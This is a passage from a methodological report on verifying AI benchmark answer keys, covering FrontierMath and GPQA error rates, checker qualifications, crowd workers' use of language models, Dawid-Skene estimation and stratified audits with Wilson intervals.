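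The remaining explanation is the depth of the checking, and how much of the gap it explains depends on what was wrong with the 147 faulty problems. If most had missing assumptions, a change of definition could account for most of the gap. If most had wrong answers or faulty checking code, as the commentary suggests, the rate of such errors was well above 19%, the highest rate the small sample allows, and the reviewers must have missed many of them. Someone who solves a problem without seeing the author's solution is more likely to catch a lost sign than someone who reads through that solution. The evidence therefore favours depth as the main cause, but it comes from a secondary source. Epoch could settle the question by publishing the 147 errors by type.

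Some errors could be found without a deep check. The first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense as written. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, reports that its author found the fault in five minutes, after the problem had been public for four months. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake but said models seemed to have interpreted the problem as he intended.

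The opposite happened with another public problem, whose wording contained an error. Several models had correctly answered the problem as worded, but their answer didn't match the key. Epoch fixed the wording in January 2026, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. On the same day it corrected the grader for a Tier 4 problem, which had been rejecting right answers from five versions of OpenAI's models. Anyone who had solved these problems blind and submitted the answers through the real grader would have had a good chance of finding both faults.

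Blind solutions would have been expensive, though. The original plan was for about 20% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 to take a strong mathematician several hours, 40% about a day or more, and 40% several days. If those mean 4, 8 and 24 working hours, one blind solution for each of the 300 problems would take about 4,100 hours, or roughly $400,000 at $100 an hour. Many attempts would also fail, and a failed attempt gives almost no evidence about whether the answer key is right. When Epoch gave eight teams of strong students and experts 4.5 hours to work on 23 of the problems, the average team solved 19%. A blind check of 35 randomly chosen problems, with enough time for each, would have been affordable and far more informative than a second reading.

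### What the errors did to the scores

Epoch reports that scores rose across the board on the second version while the ranking of models stayed similar. The best published scores also rose. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, published before the audit, reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the corrected problems. Because these are different models, the increase reflects both better mathematical ability and better answer keys.

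GPT-5.5 allows a closer comparison, although its two scores come from different test set-ups. It scored 35.4% on the old Tier 4 at its launch, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5*. It scored about 75% on the new one, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. If 38% of the old problems were faulty and the model never matched a faulty answer key, a model that solves 75% of sound problems would have scored about 47% on the old version. The errors could explain about 28 points of the roughly 40-point gap. The remaining 12 or so could come from the different set-ups, or from chance, since the old score is based on only 48 problems.

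The errors also misled Epoch about what models could do. In October 2025 it reported that 127 runs of various models had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, assumed 10% to be cautious, and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. But the audit left only 57% of the original problems in those tiers unchanged. If models seldom matched faulty answer keys, they had already solved nearly all the sound problems. Epoch had also run GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, without success. It took this as evidence about the model's limits, but wrong keys would have produced the same result.

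The second version looks sounder, at least in Tier 4. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* page lists a September 2026 evaluation by Epoch in which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the private problems. Lucky guesses can't explain that, since Epoch designed the problems to give less than a 1% chance of guessing right. However, OpenAI has access to more than half of the original Tier 4 solutions, which weakens the evidence.

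### GPQA: experts who tried the questions

GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, used a deeper check from the start. Two experts in the relevant field attempted each question. In a post published by NYU, one of its makers says the experts matched the question writer's answer 65% of the time on the full collection. The formula for a model's measured score applies to experts too, so their agreement depends both on how many questions are faulty and on how often they solve the sound ones. A 65% match therefore doesn't mean that the other 35% of the keys were wrong.

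An agreement rate of 65% could mean that all the questions are sound and experts solve 65% of them, or that 35% of the questions are faulty and experts solve all the rest. Most combinations in between are more plausible than either extreme.

GPQA tries to separate expert mistakes from faulty questions through a review of all the experts' responses. In a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question writer, the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate to 74%. The remaining 26% still includes experts who were wrong without realizing it, so it is closer to an upper limit on the questions' error rate than an estimate of it.

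A hypothetical example shows how much a second solver adds. Suppose 10% of the questions are faulty, and experts solve 70% of the sound ones and match a faulty key 20% of the time. Experts then agree with the answer key 65% of the time, as in GPQA. If the two experts' results are independent, the questions divide as follows.

| Result | Share of all questions | Faulty questions among them |
|---|---|---|
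| Both experts match the key | 44.5% | 0.9% |
| Only one matches | 41% | 8% |
| Neither matches | 14.5% | 44% |

Even when both experts disagree with the key, the question is slightly more likely to be sound than faulty. But it is about fifty times more likely to be faulty than a question on which both agree, so these questions are a good place to look for errors. Dropping them without investigating would discard many sound questions and make the benchmark easier.

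The GPQA Diamond subset contains only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. Because the questions were selected for agreement, perfect agreement within Diamond is not further evidence that the answer keys are right. The post puts the share of sound questions there between 74% and 100%. Its author suspects that experts rarely matched a key for the wrong reasons, but calls this an intuition that nobody has measured.

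One quantum physics question shows how a flawed item can survive blind solving. The first expert conceded a careless mistake, liked the question, and pointed out that a solver could find the answer by elimination. The second explained that the wording wrongly attributed to states a mathematical property that only operations on states can have. One of the formulas was also wrong. A physicist who wrote in after release could still tell which option the writer intended. The makers had scheduled only one round of revision, after the first expert's review, so the second expert's correction came too late to be included.

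The cost was modest compared with FrontierMath's. Each expert attempt took about 15 minutes, at nearly $100 an hour, so two attempts cost about $50 a question and took as long as writing the question. The whole project cost about $120,000, including attempts by three non-experts at each question.

### Counting blind checks separately

*FactoryBench*, which has 69,691 questions about data from industrial robots, distinguishes between kinds of human evidence. It publishes 102 expert solutions, each with a derivation and runnable code, and states that they certify no other items. Sixty-seven of the solutions are for questions in the two easier levels. It separately reports a blind re-check that reproduced 19 of 20 stored answers.

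The paper separately counts the 20 items, out of 67, that had the deeper check. A single count of "67 expert-verified items" could have led readers to assume that all of them had it. The deeper check provides only limited evidence about the error rate. If the 20 items were a random sample, one mismatch would be compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, and the mismatch may have been the solver's mistake. However, the makers generated all the questions from 21 templates, so finding a fault in one template can lead to thousands of corrections.

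The makers also had a robotics expert take a 60-item test, but they don't count those items as verified. The expert scored 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1 on the two easier levels but only 0.63 on the third, which tests predictions of what would have happened if something had gone differently. The makers attribute the low score to a lack of suitable tools for such predictions, not to defective items. That is plausible, but the score alone can't rule out defective items, for the same reason that GPQA's 65% can't.

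### The objection that coverage encourages shallow checks

A team that must publish its item coverage has an incentive to check many items quickly. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items, 100 of them with wrong keys, and the team has 100 hours of expert time. It can read every item and key for three minutes, or solve 200 random items blind at half an hour each. Assume reading catches a fifth of the wrong keys among the items checked, and blind solving catches nine tenths.

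| | Read everything | Solve a sample blind |
|---|---|---|
| Item coverage | 100% | 10% |
| Wrong keys found | 20 | 9 |
| Apparent error rate | 1% | 4.5% |
| Wrong keys left after repairs | 80 | 91 |

The true error rate is 5%, so the blind sample describes the benchmark much more accurately, but the team that only read the items can publish higher coverage and a lower error rate. A rule requiring only coverage would favor that team on both measures. FrontierMath had full coverage in this sense when it was announced.

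Still, reading everything was useful because it removed more wrong keys. A sensible team with a larger budget would do both. The objection is a good reason not to publish coverage by itself, but the team should still report it, with a separate count for each depth of checking, for example "2,000 items read with their keys, 200 of these solved blind, 9 keys corrected as a result".

Teams could still exaggerate the depth of their checks by calling an item "solved" when the checker only glanced at it and agreed with the answer. Reporting the typical time per item and the number of disagreements would make this harder. Readers would doubt that someone solved a research-level mathematics problem in ten minutes without seeing the answer, and solvers who never disagreed with a hard benchmark's answer key had probably seen it.

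A report can state the depth of a check in very little space. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems that people or AI have translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Google's Formal Conjectures project translated 50 of them, and Epoch directed an AI to translate the other 18. All 18 have passed what Epoch calls an initial review, but Epoch adds that its reviewers are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. Without that addition, the review would read as full coverage.

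## Deciding who is qualified to check

A deep check can still fail if the checker doesn't know the subject well enough. Epoch's reviewers could read every line of a Lean translation of an Erdős problem and miss a fault that a Lean expert would see at once. When a benchmark's makers report how many items people checked and how deeply, they should also explain what qualified those people to check them.

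### Degrees, specialities, tests and records

The usual evidence of competence is a credential, such as a degree or professional licence. Credentials are easy to verify, but they cover a whole field and are weak evidence that someone can check a particular item. The reviewers of *Humanity's Last Exam* had graduate degrees, for example, but many of the questions were far outside what any one degree covers. Credentialed people also make mistakes in their own field. Practising radiologists have an error rate of about 3–5%, according to research cited in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021).

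A speciality that matches the item is better evidence that a checker is qualified, even for subjects that everybody seems to understand. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts' and crowd workers' judgments of how empathetic messages were. The two groups' chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 out of 1 across aspects of empathy, with a median of 0.33. The crowd also gave higher ratings than the experts. One likely reason is that the crowd workers had no training in the theories behind the rating criteria and gave credit for kind intentions, while the experts looked at what the message expressed. Hiring more crowd workers would not correct a bias that most of them share.

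Makers can also test candidates on items with known answers. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 crowd workers took a qualification task, marking errors in AI-generated text. All of them spoke English as a first language and had an approval rate above 99% on earlier jobs, but the researchers required a minimum score and invited only 50 to the main task. A near-perfect approval rate is evidently weak evidence that someone can do a particular job.

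Short tests can identify people who can't do the work, but they don't reliably separate good checkers from excellent ones. A candidate who gets 18 of 20 items right could have a true accuracy from 68% to 99%. The test's answer key may also be wrong, in which case people who make the same mistakes as its author score higher.

The best evidence that someone is qualified to check a benchmark is a measured record of their work on the same kind of item. Benchmark makers can collect this record during the project. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), two experienced annotators independently labelled 924 sentences in five batches. The researchers measured agreement after every batch, which let them clarify the guidelines before the next one. Elsewhere in the study, two annotators misread the instructions and assigned a sentiment to every possible category. Checking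 their first batch could have revealed this mistake, which no credential would have shown.

### How many laypeople equal one expert

An influential early study, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), suggested that experts were often unnecessary. The researchers hired Mechanical Turk workers for five language tasks and collected ten judgements of each item. In one task, workers rated 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers then averaged the ratings of more and more workers until the average matched other experts' ratings as closely as a single expert did.

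On average this took four workers. It took only two for anger, disgust and sadness, but seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short. All 7,000 ratings together cost $2.

In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages: the head of a company, of the United States, or of another country. The majority disagreed with the expert answer key only once, by nine votes to one, on a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The key was wrong, because it marked him as the head of a company.

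The finding that four laypeople equal one expert came from tasks that needed little more than fluent English. Voting works when each person is right more often than not and people make different mistakes. If five people each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if a common misconception reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. For anyone outside the field, many items in today's hard benchmarks are like the second case, so the finding is little help in deciding who should check a question on quantum physics.

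### What papers reveal about their labellers

Readers often can't judge how competent the labellers were because papers don't describe them. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), Geiger, Yu and colleagues recorded what 164 papers, mostly about classifying tweets, reported about their human labellers. The 2021 study did the same for 200 papers from many fields, published from 2013 to 2018.

| | Twitter papers | Papers from many fields |
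|---|---|---|
| Papers with new human labels | 74 | 45 |
| No information about who labelled | 24% | 42% |
| Labellers other than the authors, with a claim of expertise | 22% | 20% |
| Some details of training | 15% | 16% |
| No information on whether several people labelled the same item | 46% | 69% |

The figures for expertise are generous. In the Twitter study, the researchers accepted any claim that the labellers were better qualified than an average person, including one paper's claim that its students understood how people use emojis. Both studies are also old and mostly concern training data, where a wrong label usually does less damage than in a test.

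The undergraduates in the 2021 study were generalists who spent four weeks in training and practised on 40 papers. According to the researchers' own records, their individual answers before discussion still matched the final ones only 73% of the time on average. Most disagreements arose because one student had missed a passage that another had found, and they usually ended once the group saw it. For work like this, adding a second reader may help more than finding a better-qualified first one.

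### Checkers who use language models

Since 2023, benchmark makers have also had to ask whether the people they hired did the work themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They logged keystrokes and trained a classifier to distinguish older human summaries from ChatGPT's. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the 46 summaries. The sample was small, but the classifier labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

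The researchers then tried to prevent this on Prolific, a platform designed for research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they divided 720 workers among nine conditions. With no restrictions, an estimated 28% used a language model. Asking workers directly not to use one, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced this to 16%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used one was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the strictest detection rules admitted it.

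More recent evidence suggests that the practice has persisted. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. All these figures concern written answers, and a worker who only has to choose between two labels gains less from using a model. But solving a hard benchmark item blind is slow work, so the temptation to use a model is probably at least as strong as it is for written answers.

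A checker who uses a model may well give better answers. In the Prolific study, model-assisted summaries kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40% against 31%). But the check is no longer independent of the systems the benchmark is supposed to test. If models share a misconception, a checker who consults one may confirm a wrong answer in the key, and the error will count as human agreement.

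### Estimating error rates without known answers

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each checker's error rate when nobody knows the right answers. It needs only a set of items that several people have judged. It relies on accurate checkers agreeing with the others more often than careless ones do.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each label the same 100 records "safe" or "unsafe", and about half the records are really safe.

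| Who disagrees with the other two | Records |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47 |
| Ana | 11 |
| Ben | 21 |
| Carla | 21 |

The method can start by treating the majority as right. By that standard, Ana is right on 89 records and Ben and Carla on 79 each. It then uses these accuracies to reconsider every record. When Ana disagrees with the other two, the odds that she is right are

(0.89 ÷ 0.11) × (0.21 ÷ 0.79)² ≈ 0.57

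That is a 36% chance, so the majority is less certain than it seemed. The method then recalculates everyone's accuracy using these probabilities instead of the majority vote, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. Here the accuracies settle at 95% for Ana and 70% each for Ben and Carla. For each of the 11 disputed records, the odds that Ana is right and the majority is wrong are then (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70)² ≈ 3.5, or a 78% chance.

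The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, since a checker may rarely miss an unsafe record but raise many false alarms. It also accounts for how common each label is, which matters a great deal for answer keys because most are right. If the three were judging whether keys are wrong, and only 10% of keys were, Ana would have a 28% chance of being right when she alone objected.

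This calculation needs at least three checkers. Ana and Ben agree on 68 of the 100 records, which is the expected number if their accuracies are 95% and 70%, but also if both are 80%. A third person's judgements make it possible to tell these cases apart.

The method assumes that, for a given true label, people make mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Carla both copy their answers from the same language model, which is right 70% of the time. They now agree with each other on all 100 records, and Ana agrees with them on 68. The method estimates that Ben and Carla are never wrong and that Ana, who is actually the best checker of the three, is right only 68% of the time.

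Including some items with known answers guards against this, because Ben and Carla would get about 30% of those wrong. Snow and colleagues used such items in their version of the method, measuring each worker's errors against expert labels and giving more weight to reliable workers' votes. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on putting events in order.

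### How many raters an item needs

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, which Google Research published in March 2026, argue that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their advice is about how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item, so that a comparison of two models would give the same result when repeated.

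The advice comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fitted a simulator to real human judgements, for example about whether comments were toxic. One simulated model answered as the human raters would, and random noise distorted the other's answers. The researchers varied the total number of ratings and the number per item (from 1 to 500), and recorded when a statistical test could detect the better model. The table below gives the smallest total that worked at one noise level, with the number of ratings per item that gave the clearest result.

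| Judgements | Scored against the majority vote | Scored against the full split of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

If a benchmark scores models against a majority vote, adding items generally helps more than adding raters. If it tests whether models reproduce the range of human opinion, such as a 60–40 split, adding raters per item helps more. There are exceptions, including a set of job-related tweets with 12 categories, where even majority-vote scoring worked best with 100 ratings per item.

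The large numbers in the last column should be read with caution. At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. That can be enough in the simulation because the worse model has the same amount of noise on every item. Real models are better on some topics than on others, and eight comments can't represent all the ways a comment can be toxic. The result also depends on the statistic. For the same three sets of judgements, the confidence intervals for the split of opinion were narrowest with only five to seven ratings per item. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on new ratings, which their laboratory could not afford to collect.

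Other studies differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which also used simulations, found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make the best use of a fixed budget. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The second study compared only one rating with two, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from many more.

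Raters' habits complicate the calculation further, since a strict rater is strict on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of toxic comments, which raised the number of ratings needed to compare models by majority vote from 500 to 2,500. Researchers can do this analysis only if the dataset identifies which ratings came from the same person, and many datasets don't.

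A small pilot can replace a universal rule. For *PainterBench* (2026), in which people rate the creativity of drawings, the makers first collected ratings of 30 drawings and measured *r*, the correlation between two raters' scores for the same drawing. For the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75 on a scale up to 1, the number of raters must be at least

3 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

Five raters are enough if the correlation is 0.39, the value the makers calculated from an earlier collection of drawings. They instead used a cautiously low estimate of 0.2 from their pilot, which requires 12 raters, and collected 12 ratings of each drawing.

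A chemistry question with one correct answer does not need ten chemists to check it. When expert time is limited, it is sensible to have one specialist check each of many such questions and three specialists check some of the same ones, so that the benchmark's maker can estimate how often the specialists are wrong.

### When qualified people disagree

Some items have no single right answer. Suppose ten qualified people all call one comment toxic, but only six of them call another toxic. A majority vote labels both comments toxic, so a model that calls the second one harmless gets no credit, although four of the ten people agree with it. The benchmark should record the 6–4 split for that comment or accept either answer.

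Disagreement can also come from the categories. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examines a test in which models choose the meaning of a word from a list. Three lexicographers independently judged 363 items, and only 307 still had a defensible label after the team reviewed the disagreements. The remaining disagreements, among both models and lexicographers, were mostly about distinctions finer than the task requires. Those distinctions came from WordNet, the dictionary database that supplied the meanings. In 2008, untrained workers had no such trouble separating the three meanings of "president", which were far apart. The lexicographers had harder items, but the comparison suggests that the choice of categories can matter as much as the choice of checkers. Merging meanings that experts can't reliably separate would be more honest than choosing one of them by vote.

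Some disagreements come from mistakes, as when one checker counts 190 diagonals and another counts 170. A practical test is to show each checker the other's evidence and reasons. If one of them then concedes, as Geiger's students usually did, the disagreement was a mistake. If both are qualified and neither changes their mind, a single answer probably misrepresents the item.

The labelling instructions may also be at fault. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled research questions in astronomy, for instance by whether later work had answered them. They gave the same label less than half the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.17. Adding an expert did not solve the problem. AI models agreed with the expert slightly more than the other two human raters agreed with each other, but no rater,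 human or model, applied the labels reliably. The researchers plan to use fewer labels with stricter criteria, and to measure human agreement before scoring anyone against the labels. Other benchmark makers should do the same, because better-qualified raters won't fix labels that nobody can apply consistently.

### Independence

Competent checkers may still have reasons to approve an item. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) audited all 1,000 items of a benchmark that tests whether models can recognize unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Each item is a complete record of an agent's work, with a verdict of safe or unsafe. Unsafe records also have labels for the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the harm it caused. An automated process generated the records and the labels.

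Five members of the author team, all computer science graduate students who had done research on agent safety, did the audit. Two of them independently reviewed each record, and a third settled any disagreement. They changed 5 verdicts and 165 of the more detailed labels. Since they reviewed every record, item coverage is 100% if the students count as qualified. Treating them as qualified is reasonable for most of the labels, but less clearly so for those about financial or medical harm.

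Authors know their own definitions better than anyone, and the ATBench team published corrections, so it did more than approve its own work. But authors want their benchmark to succeed and know what each kind of item is supposed to show, so they may overlook what an outsider would question. The researchers who audited MMLU, by contrast, had no stake in its answer keys.

The reviewers also saw the existing labels and judged whether the record supported them. In a separate study, three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records from scratch. Their labels matched the final ones 85% of the time for both the source of the risk and the harm, but only 67% of the time for the way the agent failed. The audit had changed only about 13% of the failure labels, so labelling from scratch produced far more disagreement than reviewing did, even though the students' labels were compared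 with the corrected ones.

One explanation is that reviewers tend to accept a plausible label once they have seen it. The paper instead attributes the gap to the 14 types of failure being hard to tell apart. The rules also require a single label even when several fit, so some of these disagreements are probably legitimate. A model that matched the failure labels as often as these students did would score about 67%. The best model scored 16.5%, so ambiguous labels can't account for most of its failures. The second study did not cover the safe-or-unsafe verdicts, so the author team's audit is still the main human evidence for those.

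Benchmark makers can measure how much a suggested label influences people by having others judge the same items without it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used this design for AI-suggested labels, with a control group in which five people independently judged each text. A team that can only afford to have its own members do the full audit could still pay a few outsiders to solve a small random sample blind, then report the two results separately.

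### What to publish about checkers

Makers can describe their checkers in some detail without naming them. The following example is for the chemistry items of an imaginary benchmark.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and workload | 6 people, who checked 40 to 90 items each |
| Competence | All have a doctorate in chemistry, and 4 checked only items in their own branch |
| Test | 15 people tried 20 items with known answers, and the 6 who got at least 16 right passed |
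| Preparation | Two hours of training with feedback, plus published written instructions |
| Ties | 1 is an author of the benchmark, and none works for a company whose models it tests |
| Conditions | They solved items alone, without seeing the key |
| AI tools | The rules allowed web search but not language models, and the team recorded checkers' screens |
| Agreement | On 100 items that two people solved, they agreed on 88 before discussion |
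| Pay | $80 an hour |

Much of this would also fit into CrowdWorkSheets, a template for documenting crowdsourced data. The same facts are useful to report about people who check grades, such as physicians who review the marks on medical answers.

Makers should also give each checker a random code and publish individual judgements under it, along with the final key. Other researchers could then estimate error rates with the Dawid-Skene method, see whether one person caused most of the disagreements, and find items on which checkers were evenly split, none of which they can do from the majority answers alone.

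Identifying checkers by a code does not guarantee anonymity. If a benchmark has a single checker for Tibetan grammar and reports that person's degree, country and years of experience, colleagues may recognize them. In small fields, makers can give ranges, combine related subjects or leave out the country. Before the work starts, they should tell checkers exactly what they will publish.

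## Choosing which items to check and reporting by category

Most teams don't have enough expert time to check every item, so they check only some. The conclusions they can draw about the whole benchmark depend on how they chose those items.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,200 maths items, 600 biology items and 200 law items. The team, mostly mathematicians, checks 600 random maths items, 60 random biology items and no law items. It finds 12 label errors in maths and 12 in biology. It could truthfully report that qualified people checked 33% of the items (660 of 2,000) and found errors in 3.6% of those (24 of 660). A reader would probably take 3.6% as the benchmark's error rate, but that figure would be far too low.

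| Subject | Items | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1,200 | 600 | 12 | 2% | 1.1–3.5% |
| Biology | 600 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 12–32% |
| Law | 200 | 0 | none | unknown | 0–100% |

Maths got 91% of the checks but makes up only 60% of the benchmark, and it has far fewer errors than biology. To correct for this, the team can multiply each subject's error rate by its share of the benchmark and add up the results:

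0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × law's rate = 7.2% + 0.1 × law's rate

Law's rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the estimate for the whole benchmark lies between 7.2% and 17.2%. Even if every law item is sound, the estimate is twice the pooled figure. Adding a confidence interval to the pooled figure would make it more misleading, because the interval would run from 2.5% to 5.4%, which looks precise but lies entirely below the estimated range.

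Error rates in real benchmarks can differ this much between categories. *HLE-Verified* found large differences between subjects. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) found large differences between sources when they adapted English speech benchmarks for Korean in *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU*. Before translating, they had two language models check 4,308 source questions for wrong answer keys. The models agreed on errors in 5.1% of the questions overall, but the rate ranged from 0.1% in one source to 13.4% in another. The worst source supplied 23% of the questions and 61% of these errors.

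### Full checks and random audits

A full check has no sampling error. If qualified people check all 2,000 items and find 150 errors, they don't need to estimate how many errors are in unchecked items. They may still have missed some errors, and how many depends on how thorough the check was and who did it. A full check is also the only design that gives the team a chance to repair every faulty item.

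In a random audit, a computer picks the items, and every item is equally likely to be chosen. The unchecked items should then resemble the checked ones, within a margin the team can calculate. Letting checkers choose their own items biases the sample, because they will tend to choose ones they understand. Taking the first 60 items in the file also biases it if one contributor wrote them all.

The team also has to keep items in the sample when a reviewer can't resolve them. Suppose the biologist gives up on 10 of the 60 biology items and finds 12 errors in the other 50. The 10 abandoned items are probably harder or worse written than the rest, so reporting 12 out of 50 could hide errors. A better report would list the 10 items as unresolved and give the sample's error rate as between 20% and 37%, depending on how many of them are faulty.

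Most of what the team can conclude depends on having selected items at random. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) work out what partial checks establish by themselves about the accuracy of a model's answers, and the same algebra works for faulty items. If nothing is known about how the team chose items to check, the unchecked items could all be sound or all be faulty. In the invented benchmark, 24 items have known errors and 1,340 are unchecked, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 68.2%. Random selection within maths and biology narrows this range to between 7.2% and 17.2%.

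An audit stratified by category draws a separate random sample from each category. Without stratifying, the sample may contain very few items from small categories. A random 100 of the 2,000 items would include only about 10 law items, and might by chance include only 5. Stratifying lets the team choose how many items to draw from each category, but the team must then weight the results by category size, as the audit of MMLU did after taking 100 questions from every subject.

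### Intervals for small samples

The usual textbook interval for an error rate *p* found in *n* items is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For biology it gives 9.9% to 30.1%, which is reasonable, but it fails when errors are rare. One error in 50 items gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, and an error rate can't be negative. With no errors, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though 50 correct items don't prove that the whole benchmark is free of errors.

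The Wilson interval avoids both problems. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for the success rates of AI agents, and it works the same way for error rates:

Centre = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Half-width = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For biology, with *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 60, the centre is 21.8% and the half-width is 10.0 points, so the interval runs from about 12% to 32%. The centre is a little above 20% because the formula pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. One error in 50 items gives an interval from 0.4% to 10.5%.

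*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the interval methods on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer items. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative. Wilson intervals are about as convenient as the textbook version because the free Python library SciPy computes them.

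When a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n* on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* items are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper limit is therefore about 10% after 30 clean items, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300.

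Even a small sample of law items would therefore be useful. If a lawyer checked 30 at random and found no errors, law's error rate would probably be below 10%, and the estimate for the whole benchmark would narrow from 7.2–17.2% to 7.2–8.2%. If the lawyer found three errors, the Wilson interval for law would be 3.5% to 26%. Because law is only a tenth of the benchmark, law errors would then add between 0.4 and 2.6 points to the total.

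The range from 7.2% to 17.2% still treats the rates for maths and biology as exact. Choi and colleagues give the variance of a weighted estimate as the sum, over the categories, of

(category's share)² × (1 − fraction checked) × (variance within the category) ÷ (number checked)

For maths and biology together, this gives a margin of about 3 points either way, so a fuller range for the benchmark is roughly 4% to 20%. Biology accounts for 97% of the variance, though it makes up only a third of the items in the two subjects, so checking the other 600 maths items would hardly change the margin.

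All these formulas assume that errors in different items are independent. If the 60 biology items came in 12 groups of five, each group based on one diagram, a mislabelled diagram could spoil all five. At worst, the sample would give only as much information as 12 independent items, and the interval around 20% would run from 6% to 48%. The same applies to items generated from a shared template. Checking one item from each of many groups gives a more precise estimate than checking the same number of items from a few groups.

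### Two stratified audits from 2026

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is a set of experiments on whether models know their own limits and act on that knowledge. It reports that a human audit of 420 automatically produced labels found one genuine error, a rate of 0.24%. The auditor was an author of the benchmark and worked with the automatic scores hidden. However, the labels came from six experiments, which the audit covered very unevenly.

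| Part of *MIRROR* | Labels checked | Genuine errors | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.4–10.5% |
| Experiments 3 and 9 | 50 each | 0 | Below about 6% in each |
| Experiments 4 and 5 | 25 each | 0 | Below about 12% in each |
| Experiment 6b | All 220 | 0 | No errors found in a full check |

More than half of the labels came from the one experiment that the auditor checked completely. They make the pooled error rate look very low but provide no information about the other five experiments. The only error was in a sample of 50 from one of those five, so the best estimate for that experiment is 2%, about eight times the pooled figure. Readers can calculate this because Wang publishes the counts for each experiment.

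The headline figure of 0.24% also depends on what counts as an error. It excludes failures to extract the model's answer correctly, which made up nearly all of the roughly 10% of cases where the auditor disagreed with the automatic label. These are grading errors and can still change a score. According to the benchmark's documentation, some of the 597 tasks in Experiment 9 may also have wrong answer keys, because a planned check by several language models was not finished. Finding no wrong keys in a sample of 50 is compatible with about 35 wrong keys among the 597.

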